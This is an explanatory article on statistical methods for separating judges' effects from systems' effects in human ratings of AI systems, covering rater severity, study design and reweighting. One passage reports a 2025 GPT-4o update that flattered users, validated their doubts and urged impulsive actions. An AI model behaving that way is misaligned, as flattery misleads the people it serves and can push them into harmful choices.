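# Separating the judge from the system in human-rated AI evaluations

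## What a human rating of an AI system measures

Developers and researchers often evaluate an AI system by collecting people's responses to it. People may score its answers for helpfulness, vote for the better of two answers, guess whether it is lying, report their opinion before and after talking with it, or decide whether an attack has made it misbehave. These responses depend on the person as well as the system. A judge is any person whose rating, vote, verdict or change of mind is used as data. The judge's disposition is whatever that person brings to the task that would affect their response no matter which system they were judging.

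Suppose that two chatbots, A and B, are equally good, and each would average 5.0 on a 7-point scale if everyone in a pool of judges rated it. Half the judges in the pool are lenient and add 0.8 points to every rating, and the other half are harsh and subtract 0.8. Three people rate A and three others rate B. A gets two lenient judges and one harsh one, so its scores are 5.8, 5.8 and 4.2, with a mean of 5.27. B gets one lenient judge and two harsh ones, so its mean is 4.73. A's lead of 0.53 points comes entirely from the difference in judges. If the same three people had rated both chatbots, the difference would have been zero.

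### The parts of a score

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, write a single score as a sum:

score = mean + system + judge + item + judge-by-system + system-by-item + judge-by-item + residual

An item is the prompt, question, topic or task on which people judge the system. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains the version for examinations, in which the test-taker replaces the system and the essay prompt replaces the item. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same sum for tests of how well people work with AI. Every term after the mean is a deviation that averages to zero. The table below breaks down an invented score of 6 that one judge gave to one coding assistant's answer to one prompt.

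| Term | What it stands for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average over all systems, judges and items | 5.0 |
| System | How far this assistant lies above or below that average, over all judges and items | +0.3 |
| Judge | How much higher or lower this judge scores than judges in general | +0.8 |
| Item | How much higher or lower answers to this prompt score in general | −0.4 |
| Judge-by-system | How much more this judge favours this assistant than other judges do | +0.5 |
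| System-by-item | How much better or worse than usual this assistant does on this prompt | −0.2 |
| Judge-by-item | How much kinder or stricter than usual this judge is about this prompt | +0.1 |
| Residual | Everything else: a lucky output, a slip, a passing mood, a reaction peculiar to this judge, assistant and prompt together | −0.1 |

Only the +0.3 is the system effect, the part of the score due to the assistant. An analyst can't determine it from a single score, but can use many scores to estimate how much each term varies. The variance from one source is called its variance component. For the two chatbots, the judge effects are +0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, so the judge component is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and the system component is zero. The model treats the terms as uncorrelated, so the components add up to the total variance and an analyst can compare them as shares of it.

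The share of the variance in ratings that comes from each source differs a great deal between kinds of study. In Brennan's worked example, an invented writing test, differences between the writers account for 39% of the variance, and the tendency of particular writers to do well on particular prompts accounts for another 23%. Differences in the raters' strictness account for 3%, and their favouring of particular writers for 6%. An examiner with those figures should add prompts before adding raters. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found nearly the reverse when they audited their own benchmark. Eight language models had summarised sentences in emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers had rated every model's summaries of 290 sentences on a 5-point scale. The judges' mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences between the judges accounted for 22.1% of the total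 variation, and differences between the systems for 0.7%. The best and worst systems were 0.34 points apart, less than a quarter of the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges.

Exam marking had this problem long before AI evaluation did. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Francis Edgeworth compared two examiners' marks for the same 400 English compositions. One examiner marked about 20 points higher than the other, on an average of 227. Edgeworth called such a constant difference a "personal equation" and recognized that it doesn't change the candidates' ranking if it affects all of them equally. But most of the disagreement remained after he subtracted it, and the two marks for a composition still typically differed by 28% of the average mark. According to *The Grabovsky Curve*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, the scores that experts gave the same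 essay in the early 20th century commonly varied about as much as scores did between examinees, and the psychometrician Darrell Bock found the same in a California teachers' examination ninety years later.

Psychologists who study first impressions drew attention to the judge-by-system term. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analysed 2.6 million ratings of 120 faces on traits such as trustworthiness. On average, 29.1% of the variance came from the raters, 10.0% from the faces and 15.6% from particular pairings of the two. The last figure could be estimated because participants rated each face twice. With one rating per face, a lasting personal reaction can't be told apart from a momentary slip. In an AI evaluation, a judge usually rates each system on several items, which serves the same purpose.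 The size of the pairing term depends on the question. In the laboratory sessions of *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships*, 49% of the variance in liking came from the particular pair of people, while for assertiveness, which is easier to observe, a relatively large 27% came from the person perceived. Judges' personal reactions to particular systems will probably vary more when they are asked how much they like a chatbot than when they are asked whether its code runs.

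The judge's share of the variance can differ between measures taken from the same task. In *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, a lie-detection paper that drew on more than 45,000 judgements, judges accounted for 12% of the variance in verdicts of "lie" or "truth" and for almost none of the variance in accuracy.

### What judges bring to the task

A rater's simplest disposition is severity, the tendency to give the same outputs lower scores than other raters do, and it is often large. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams working with and without generative AI, four people scored the same set of proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36.

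Judges also differ in scale use, meaning how they spread their ratings over the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reanalysed the ratings that 15 trained judges gave to news summaries, most of them machine-written, in an OpenAI dataset. Many of the judges readily gave 7 out of 7, while Rater 10 tended to keep to the middle. A judge who keeps to the middle narrows the gap between a good system's scores and a bad one's, and a judge who jumps between the extremes widens it.

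Discrimination is how strongly a judge's responses follow real differences in quality, or at least the differences that a statistical model estimates from everyone's ratings. If one of two coding assistants writes programs that crash on empty input, a judge who runs the programs might give it a 3 and the other a 6. A judge who only skims the explanations may also use the whole scale, but the scores will have little to do with whether the code works. Giving similar scores to two groups of work doesn't prove that a judge has low discrimination. In *Too Late to Prune*, one of the four judges scored work done with and without AI almost alike but, like the other three, preferred proposals from the early, searching stage to those from the later selection stage. That judge could evidently detect some differences, and may have placed less value on what AI contributed.

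A stable judge-by-system interaction would be a matter of taste, with one judge favouring a system's style more than other judges do. In the emoji benchmark, one judge's rating rose by 0.33 points for every additional emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's did not rise. Some models habitually produced nearly five emojis and others fewer than three, so the first judge's taste for more emojis became a preference for certain systems. Judges can also share a preference but differ in its strength. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), all four judges preferred the AI's consultations to the human ones, by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points, so the size of the AI's advantage depends heavily on the choice of judge.

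A rater's taste can reflect professional judgment rather than whim. Three experts rated responses to mental-health conversations for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), and only about 27% of the variance in a single expert's ratings reflected differences between the responses. The study traces much of the disagreement to the experts' differing clinical frameworks, so treating it as noise would discard professional opinion.

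Trust and suspicion are expectations a judge has before using a system. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) manipulated these expectations in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 participants one of six language models and a page describing it. The page named a stronger model than the real one for some participants and a weaker one for others. Before using the model, participants led to expect too much rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those led to expect too little. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The experimenters created these expectations, but people come to ordinary evaluations with their own, drawn from advertising, league tables or a colleague's complaint.

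When a study measures how far people change their minds, the result depends on how persuadable they are. Suppose a chatbot argues for a carbon tax to two people who both start at 40 on a 100-point scale of support. One moves to 42 and the other to 60, and each would have moved about as far after reading a competent leaflet. A chatbot that happens to talk to more people like the second will look more persuasive.

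Judges change over a session as they learn, tire or get bored. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people read transcripts of conversations and guessed whether a human or a machine had taken part. Their accuracy rose from trial to trial even though they got no feedback. If every judge in such a study saw system A's transcripts first and system B's second, B would seem easier to identify as a machine.

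Of these dispositions, only severity fits neatly in the judge term. Scale use and discrimination multiply the differences between systems instead of adding a constant, so in the sum they appear as judge-by-system and judge-by-item variation, mixed with taste. Separating them requires a more elaborate rater model. Suspicion belongs to the judge term if it affects all systems equally, and to the judge-by-system term if a famous name or a fluent style triggers it. Drift over a session ends up in the residual unless someone recorded the order of the ratings. Some of the unreliability in human ratings doesn't come from any fixed disposition. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training models with human feedback, describes an attempt to predict from demographic and psychological traits which annotators would be inconsistent. The traits were almost useless as predictors.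 Inconsistency depended on the combination of person and topic, so screening people in advance would not have removed it.

### Why more ratings from the same judges do not help

Collecting more data in response to an unreliable score can make an analyst very confident in a false result. Suppose each of the six judges in the example of chatbots A and B rates 500 answers, and each judge's ratings have a standard deviation of one point around that judge's own average. The standard error that a naive analyst computes for the difference between the chatbots then falls to about 0.04. A's lead over B is still 0.53, which is now about fifteen standard errors from zero.

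Brennan gives the rule that averaging divides a variance component by the number of judges if it involves judges, by the number of items if it involves items, and by the product of the two if it involves both. With three judges and 500 items, the judge-by-item component shrinks by a factor of 1,500. The judge and judge-by-system components shrink only by a factor of three, and adding items does not reduce them further.

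When the same judges rate every system (a crossed design), differences in their severity cancel out of the comparison, but their tastes still affect it. The emoji benchmark used this design. A conventional analysis, which treats the sentences as a sample and the three judges as fixed, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the judges as a sample from a larger population, they found no significant differences between any of the systems. Leaving out each judge in turn changed the top-ranked system in two of the three cases. They calculated that with three judges, no number of sentences would have produced a reliable ranking.

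Three to five judges usually rate each item, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They also measured the effect of ignoring the fact that the same people rate many items. Their simulations drew repeatedly on real ratings to compare two artificial models, one slightly worse than the other. With 5,000 ratings of conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who had rated what, and 0.045 when they kept each judge's ratings together. In a second dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, and keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

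If A's developers recruit its judges from among their admirers, the bias persists however many they recruit. Randomly assigning judges to systems removes that bias, because over many repetitions of the study it would favor neither system on average. In any single study, though, one panel can still be more lenient by chance. With three judges per system drawn at random from the half-lenient, half-harsh pool, the two panels are equally lenient only 31% of the time. One of the two identical chatbots leads by 0.53 points in 47% of studies, by 1.07 in 19%, and by 1.6 in 3%. Adding judges shrinks these chance gaps, whose standard deviation is 0.21 points with 30 judges per system and 0.07 with 300.

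### Readers and participants

Someone who scores a finished answer cannot change it, and many others can score the same answer. But when raters converse with a chatbot or attack it, they help produce the output they score. Their disposition then affects the score through both what the system produces and how they judge it.

Morabito and colleagues had participants invent funny acronyms with a language model. Those who believed they had a top model sent more and shorter messages than those who believed they had a weak one, and the work they handed in was about twice as close to the model's own wording. The quality of the finished work, which another language model scored separately against a rubric, followed the model's true capability and did not differ detectably between the groups. The way the model was presented therefore influenced participants' impressions but had no detectable effect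 on the quality of their work, which is a good argument for having someone other than the participant assess what a conversation produced.

People who take part in a conversation with an AI can judge it differently from people who only read or watch it. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, interrogators who questioned their partner live told human from machine 64.8% of the time, while people who only read transcripts did so 48.6% of the time, which is about chance. The two groups were recruited from different populations, which may explain some of the gap. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) compared people who talked to a voice AI, through software that altered their voice, with people who only observed. The AI's harmless responses had the same content in both conditions, but participants rated their acceptability at 3.73 and observers at 3.27. *ChatBench* (2025) also reached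 significantly different conclusions about models when people worked with them than when the models were tested alone.

Separating the judge's effect on a rating from the system's is difficult in practice because no two participants judge the same output. A participant who rephrases a failed question will get a better answer from the same chatbot than one who gives up, and both will report honestly on what they saw. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, has the same problem. Ten failed attacks may mean that the system is robust or that the attackers were unskilled, and there is no way to tell which unless the same people have also attacked something else.

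## Deciding whose judgement the score should represent

The system effect is an average over judges, so its size depends on which judges are included. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI went with the users and released the update, which turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it four days later and has since called the release "the wrong call". Adjusting for strict and lenient judges would not have prevented this. Both groups may have reported their reactions accurately, but the users were responding to how much they liked the answers, while the testers were considering whether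 the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

### Judges as the target, or as a sample

A score can represent the verdict of the judges who took part, of a trained expert applying a rubric (a written scoring guide), or of a population of users. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI note-taking assistants. If three doctors will make the decision and nobody else will use the winner, only their opinions matter, so an analyst treats them as fixed. If the hospital wants to know what its 900 nurses would think and asks 30 of them, the analyst treats the 30 as a random sample, because 30 others would have served as well. Analysts usually treat experts applying a rubric as a random sample too, since anyone with the same training could have done the job.

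| Target | Status of the judges | What it means if one judge dislikes long notes |
|---|---|---|
| The three doctors' own verdict | Fixed | Part of the answer |
| An expert's verdict under a rubric | Random | Error, unless the rubric covers length |
| The nurses' average verdict | Random | Part of the answer, though luck affects how many such nurses are in the sample |

The choice changes the reliability that an analyst reports, even when the data stay the same. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated a study in which three language models, each with four versions of the instructions, graded requests written by 120 learners of English. Kishore measured reliability with the generalizability coefficient:

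coefficient = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The variance between the learners' requests was 1.089 and the error variance after averaging was 0.079, so the coefficient was 0.93. Most of that error, 0.051, came from the graders disagreeing about which requests were better. If those three graders are the only ones of interest, their average is the target, the 0.051 counts as true variance, and the coefficient rises to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for a claim about that panel. In the emoji benchmark, the same choice determined whether any differences between systems were significant.

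The reliability coefficient an analyst chooses sometimes shows whether the score is meant to represent a larger population of raters or only the raters in the study. According to *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) suits raters who are a random sample from a larger population, and ICC(3,1) suits raters who are the only ones of interest. However, treating raters as a random sample does not make them representative. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its human raters as a sample from a larger population, but it had only two, which is too few to show much about how raters in that population vary.

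A few datasets allow a direct check of whether experts and ordinary users would judge answers differently. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two members of each group agreed. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Even so, both groups' votes ranked the six systems in the same order. Jha attributes this partly to luck and to the wide gaps between some of the systems, and estimates that with ten systems spread over the same range, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. Hiring experts also doesn't guarantee a common expert standard, since the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs in the whole dataset.

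### Ranking systems and passing a threshold

When every judge rates every system, the judges' severity cancels out of a ranking, because a ranking only compares the assistants with each other. Deciding whether an assistant is good enough to use requires an absolute threshold, and strict judges can pull every assistant's score below a threshold it should have passed.

Chatbots A and B are again worth 5.0 points each, and their pool of judges is again half lenient and half harsh. If a company approves any chatbot that averages at least 5.2, neither should pass. Three judges from the pool who rate both chatbots will always find them equal, but in half of such studies at least two of the three judges are lenient, and both chatbots pass.

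Kishore's error formulas differ in the same way. The error for a relative question contains only the variation that reorders the things being graded, while the error for an absolute question also includes differences in severity. With a single grader and one version of the instructions, reliability is 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute scores. Some common statistics do not reflect this difference. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* warns that Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, ignores constant gaps between raters, so a high alpha does not justify trusting a cut-off.

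A threshold also depends on whose ratings it was based on. If a company chose 5.2 because its own strict staff gave that score to an acceptable product, the number means something else once customers do the rating. Votes for the better of two answers can't show by themselves whether the winner is good enough, since both answers may be poor.

### Why judges disagree

Suppose a chatbot advises someone to take ibuprofen for a headache, and several judges must answer Yes or No to the question "Is this reply harmful?" One judge presses the wrong key. Another takes "harmful" to mean harmful to a typical adult, while a third takes it to mean harmful to anyone. A fourth understands the question and thinks the advice is fine for most people but risky for someone with a stomach ulcer. This judge would defend either answer, but the form accepts only one.

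*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes questions with several valid answers from errors that arise when annotators misread the guidelines or their attention drifts. A slip of attention is an error even if the score should represent the judge's personal opinion, because the judge did not mean to give that answer. Repeating some items helps to find slips. A different reading of the question is an error if the score should represent an expert applying a rubric, but it may be part of the answer if the score should represent what users think, because users will bring their own ideas of harm to the product.

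*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how far instructions can remove differences in how people interpret the same text. The study randomly divided 60 people into three groups and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreement rose to 94%. The third group answered the same question with only a short definition and agreed 73% of the time, so the increase came from the detailed guidelines. The higher agreement shows that people can apply a written policy whether or not they share it, not that their verdicts were more correct. Detailed guidelines are therefore useful to a company enforcing its policy,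 but they would ruin a survey of what people find hateful.

Better guidelines don't necessarily help the judge who would defend either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy and model it in two steps. Each person has a response set, which contains every answer that the person considers reasonable. For a Yes/No question it can be Yes only, No only, or both. Someone with both answers in the set then picks one with some probability. The share of people who answer Yes is therefore

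share answering Yes = a + f × c

where *a* is the share who accept only Yes, *c* is the share who accept both, and *f* is the chance that a person who accepts both will choose Yes. In the general version, a matrix of such probabilities converts the distribution of response sets into the distribution of forced choices.

If 40% of people answer Yes, very different opinions could lie behind the figure:

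| Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Chance of choosing Yes if both are acceptable | Answer Yes | Would accept Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | Any | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 45% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Asking more people would measure the 40% more precisely but would not show which row is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. A company that blocks replies when at least half of people could reasonably call them harmful should let this reply through if the top row is true, and block it otherwise.

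The simplest remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and tell judges to use it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable. Evaluators can also ask for every acceptable answer. If they already have forced choices, they can collect both kinds of response for a small subset of items and estimate how often people who answered No would also have accepted Yes. In the middle row, 60 of every 100 people answered No, and 15 of those 60 (25%) would also have accepted Yes. Adding those 15 to the 40 who answered Yes recovers the 55%.

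The proof assumes that judges make no slips. The model also assumes that people with the same response set for an item choose from it with the same probabilities. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption may be false, and it probably is for many human evaluations. Suppose two panels hold the same views about which answers are reasonable, and 30% of each panel accept both answers, as in the middle row. If the people who accept both choose Yes 80% of the time on a suspicious panel and 20% of the time on a trusting one, 49% of the suspicious panel will call the reply harmful, compared with 31% of the trusting panel.

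Guerdan and colleagues built the model to choose language models that could replace human raters. In one of their 11 tasks, rating toxicity, the language model that ranked first of eight when they compared response sets ranked seventh when they compared forced choices. They didn't have people's actual response sets, so they constructed them by assuming various rates at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. These rates fell within the range they had measured in language models. The experiments therefore show that the format of the question can greatly change a ranking, but they don't measure how often real judges find two answers acceptable.

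### Reweighting a panel to match a population

When the target is a population of users and the panel has the wrong mixture of people, an analyst can reweight the judges. Suppose that programmers choose system A over system B 80% of the time, and other people choose A 30% of the time. A panel of 100 people contains 60 programmers and 40 others, so A receives 48 + 12 = 60 votes and appears to win. But only 40% of the product's users are programmers. In post-stratification, the analyst weights each judge by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel:

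| Group | Share of panel | Share of users | Weight per judge | Votes for A | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 48 | 32 |
| Others | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 60 | 50 |

Among users as a whole, the two systems tie. Both 60% and 50% are correct averages, of different groups of people.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, made this kind of adjustment to real votes. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 AI systems in conversation. Their statistical model estimates each system's overall skill and adjusts it for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. They then average the adjustments using census proportions. Age mattered most. A system's rank within an age group differed from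 its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One system from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over, so a panel of students would have overrated it as a product for the whole public.

Small groups make reweighting unreliable. If only five of the 100 panel members were non-programmers, each of them would have a weight of 12, and one person's change of mind would move A's score by 12 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues reduce this instability by pulling each group's estimates towards the overall average, which risks understating how unusual a small group is. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, had a related problem with rare labels. They simulated two kinds of annotator and copied the labels of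 the under-represented kind until the proportions matched the population. Copying labels adds no new information, but it largely repaired the predictions of models trained to recognise offensive language. It brought no clear improvement for hate speech, which was rarer.

Analysts can only reweight on traits they have measured in both the panel and the population. The worked example in *Know your population and know your model* (2019) adjusts personality scores for age and sex but not for race, because the survey's categories did not map easily onto those of the US census. Leaving out a trait can make the adjusted score less accurate than the raw one. Suppose that the non-programmers who joined the panel were unusually wary of A's chatty style, and that 45% of all non-programmers would choose A. The true figure for all users is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 45% = 59%. The raw score of 60% was close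 to this by accident, and reweighting moved it further away, to 50%.

People within a group also differ. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tried to predict how 5,002 individual annotators would label toxic comments. Adding annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and randomly shuffled groups worked about as well as the real ones. The models had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so group traits might still help predict the labels of someone about whom nothing else is known. Reweighting an average also doesn't require predicting individuals. But a panel that matches the census on four traits may still be unrepresentative in the attitudes that determine its votes.

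### One score or several

A company that must pick one default system for everyone has to weigh its users' preferences somehow, and an explicit average at least lets others see the weights. Röttger and colleagues make a similar argument for written guidelines, which let people see and challenge the standard that judges applied. Those who object to averaging say that it hides legitimate differences. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) argues that keeping every annotation avoids suppressing minority perspectives. The 50% in the programmer example could mean that every user is indifferent between A and B, so the choice hardly matters, or that users are divided, so either default leaves many of them with the system they like less.

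The objection is strongest when users can choose their own system, because each user needs the result for people with similar tastes. It also has force when a minority bears the harm, because a population-weighted average counts the people an insult targets only in proportion to their numbers. But keeping all the verdicts also keeps the judges' mistakes, and Röttger and colleagues concede that these are hard to tell from real differences of belief when evaluators encourage judges to be subjective.

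Evaluators don't have to settle this dispute before they publish if they release each judge's verdicts and the traits used for weighting, as far as privacy allows. Nobody can recover individual verdicts from an average. Jha could not repeat the comparison of experts and crowdworkers on HelpSteer2, another public dataset of ratings of AI answers, because its creators had released only combined scores.

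## Assigning judges to systems so that their effects can be separated

Once evaluators know whose judgement a score should represent, they have to decide which of those people will judge which system. This assignment determines which parts of a score cancel when an analyst compares two systems. Analysts can rarely correct fully for a poor assignment after the ratings are collected.

### Separate judges for each system

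In a nested design, each system has its own judges. Suppose ten people rate chatbot A's answers to 50 prompts, and ten other people rate chatbot B's answers to the same prompts. Subtracting B's mean score from A's cancels the overall mean, and it also cancels the average item effect because both chatbots answered the same prompts. The result is the true difference between the chatbots plus the error from five other terms.

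By Brennan's rule for averages, each of these terms shrinks with the number of judges, of items or of both. The errors in the two means are independent, so their variances add, which puts a 2 in front. With nj judges per system and ni items:

variance of (A − B) = 2 × [judge/nj + judge-by-system/nj + system-by-item/ni + judge-by-item/(nj × ni) + residual/(nj × ni)]

In a crossed design, the same ten people rate both chatbots, so the judge term drops out. The judge-by-item term also drops out, because a judge who is harsh about one prompt is harsh about both answers to it. The components in the table are invented, and a real study would have to estimate its own from its ratings.

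| Term | Component | Nested: error in each mean | Crossed: error in each mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.50 | 0.0500 | cancels |
| Judge-by-system | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| System-by-item | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Judge-by-item | 0.15 | 0.0003 | cancels |
| Residual | 1.00 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Variance of the difference (twice the sum) | | 0.1326 | 0.0320 |
| Standard error of the difference | | 0.36 | 0.18 |
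| Standard error with unlimited items | | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Three quarters of the variance in the nested study comes from the judges' severity. To match the crossed study's 0.18 with separate panels, the evaluator would need 52 judges for each chatbot, or 104 people instead of ten.

Some evaluations have to be nested, with each judge rating only one system. If one chatbot persuades a person to support a carbon tax, that person no longer holds their original opinion when they talk to the next chatbot. Nested evaluations therefore need judges to be randomly assigned to systems.

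### The same judges for every system

Adding prompts cannot bring the crossed study's standard error below 0.14, because the remaining error comes from the judges' tastes. With 10 judges, that error is √(2 × 0.10/10) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14. Only adding judges can lower this limit, and using 40 would halve it.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out which terms remain in fifteen designs and find the same kind of limit when there are few items. If a study has only eight items and they vary a lot, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real difference only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. They cite a review of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge.

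A crossed design, in which every judge rates every system, takes a lot of time. A judge who rates four systems on 60 items has to read 240 outputs. Professional translators in a recent study took about 78 seconds to assess one translated paragraph, and at that speed the job would take more than five hours. Tired judges may miss more errors, so if every judge rates system D last, its ratings may be too high. Judd and colleagues also warn that people who see every condition may carry reactions over from one to the next, or guess the purpose of the study.

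When seeing the same prompt twice would bore the judges or reveal the comparison, evaluators can counterbalance. Half the judges rate A's answers to prompts 1–25 and B's answers to prompts 26–50, and the other half do the reverse. Severity still cancels because each judge rates both chatbots equally often. The judge-by-item term no longer cancels, but it is small after averaging. With the components above, ten judges who each rate 50 answers give a standard error of 0.19, using half as many ratings as the fully crossed study. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, based their simulations on this kind of design. Each participant saw 25 items and never saw the same item from two systems, which they considered more realistic than having everyone rate everything.

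### Judges and items are both samples

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the people in their experiments as a sample but not the words. A result might hold for new participants and still depend on the particular words used. Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistake with either the judges or the prompts, and both versions produce false positives.

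Suppose two chatbots are equally good on average, and three judges rate both of them on 100 prompts. An analyst averages the three ratings of each answer and runs a t-test on the 100 differences. The test compares the average difference with the variation between prompts. A judge's overall preference for one chatbot shifts all 100 differences by the same amount, so it doesn't add to that variation. With the components in the table, the analyst calculates a standard error of 0.10 when the true one is 0.28. A test with a nominal 5% error rate then declares one chatbot better about 46% of the time.

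Now suppose that 100 judges rate both chatbots on the same ten prompts, and the analyst averages over the prompts and tests the differences between judges. If A happens to be good at four of the ten prompts, every judge sees the same lucky selection. The analyst calculates a standard error of 0.06 when the true one is 0.21, so the false-positive rate is about 55%.

Simulations based on real ratings give similar figures. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used real ratings to estimate how much judges differed in harshness and in their preferences between systems, then simulated ratings for systems of equal quality. With 100 documents and three judges who rated everything, standard tests falsely found a significant difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 judges, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*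 (Forster and Dickinson) found that tests which allow for variation in only one of the two samples could have at least ten times their nominal error rate in extreme cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports substantial biases from the same omission and recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of random variation together.

Howcroft and Rieser give the usual specification in the notation of the statistical language R:

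rating ~ system + (system | participant) + (system | item)

The first term is the difference between systems, which the study is meant to estimate. The terms in brackets let both the average rating and the gap between systems vary by participant and by item. A model that lets only the average vary accounts for differences in how severely participants rate, but not for differences in how much they prefer one system to another.

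Assigning judges carefully can make the simpler tests valid. Steen and Markert divided 100 news articles into 20 blocks of five. Each block had its own three judges, who rated all five systems' summaries of its articles. Since the blocks shared neither judges nor articles, an analyst could average the ratings in each block and treat the 20 averages as independent. A crowdsourcing job that lets people rate as many outputs as they like seldom produces such separate blocks. In their survey of 95 human evaluations of summarisers, Steen and Markert found only 26 that fully described who had judged what, so readers of the rest can't tell whether the tests were valid.

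Whether an evaluator should add judges or items depends on which vary more. Levine et al. (2022) used an experiment in which 50 people told truths and lies and also judged one another's answers. The standard deviation was 3 percentage points for judges' accuracy rates and 8 points for the rates at which judges caught different speakers. An evaluator estimating average accuracy from data like these should therefore add speakers first. The share of answers that people believed varied about equally across judges (9 points) and speakers (8 points), so a study of trust would need many of both.

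### Linking judges who rate different systems

When an evaluation has too many systems for each judge to rate them all, analysts can still compare every system if the judges' sets of systems overlap. Suppose that Ana gives systems A and B average ratings of 5.8 and 5.3, while Ben gives B and C average ratings of 4.1 and 3.9. The raw averages put A 1.9 points above C. But Ana rated B 1.2 points higher than Ben did, so she appears to be that much more lenient. If the analyst adds Ana's difference between A and B (0.5) to Ben's difference between B and C (0.2), A leads C by only 0.7 points.

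Linking A and C through B in this way removes the effect of the judges' severity, but the comparison of A with C then includes the errors from comparing A with B and B with C. A longer chain would include more errors. The result also depends on the judges' tastes. If Ben dislikes B's style more than most people do, his ratings make C look better relative to both B and A, even though he has never seen A.

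If Ben had rated C and D, the groups would be disconnected. His low scores could mean that he is strict or that C and D are poor, and the ratings would fit both explanations equally well. A statistical program may still produce a ranking, but it will rest on an assumption, such as that Ana and Ben are equally strict. Before collecting ratings, an evaluator should draw a point for every judge and system, draw a line from each judge to the systems that judge will rate, and check that the lines connect all the points. Relying on a single judge to connect two large groups is risky, because that judge's tastes and mistakes will affect every comparison between the groups.

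Having judges rate the same documents helps compare their severity, but systems can be compared without it. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used both linked and separate groups of judges in a large study of machine translation. For English to German, seven translators rotated through seven sets of documents, and each set shared two of its three translators with the next. For English to Chinese, two separate groups of three translators rated different documents, so a difference in average scores between the groups could come from their severity or from their documents. The 13 systems were still comparable because each translator rated every system on the same documents.

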